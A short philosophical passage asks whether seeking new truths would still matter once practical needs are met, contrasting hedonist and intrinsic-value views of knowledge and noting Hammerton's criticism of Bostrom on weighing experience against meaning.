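Once people had met all their practical needs, new truths would have no practical use. Mathematics would still never run out of them, and rediscovering an old truth would add nothing to the civilization's knowledge. These conclusions hold on every theory of what is good for people, but whether it would be bad for people to stop looking depends on the theory. If Stent's golden age arrived and everyone was content, a hedonist would see nothing wrong with ending the search, while someone who thought knowledge was good for people in itself would see a loss.

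Knowledge might also have value without making anyone's life better, in which case no theory of well-being could settle the matter. People who agree that knowledge is good in itself can still disagree about how good it is. Hammerton complains that Bostrom suggests rich experiences might make up for a lack of meaning but doesn't explain how to weigh one against the other. Discovery raises the same problem, since someone could admit that a new proof was worth having and still think an afternoon with friends was worth more.
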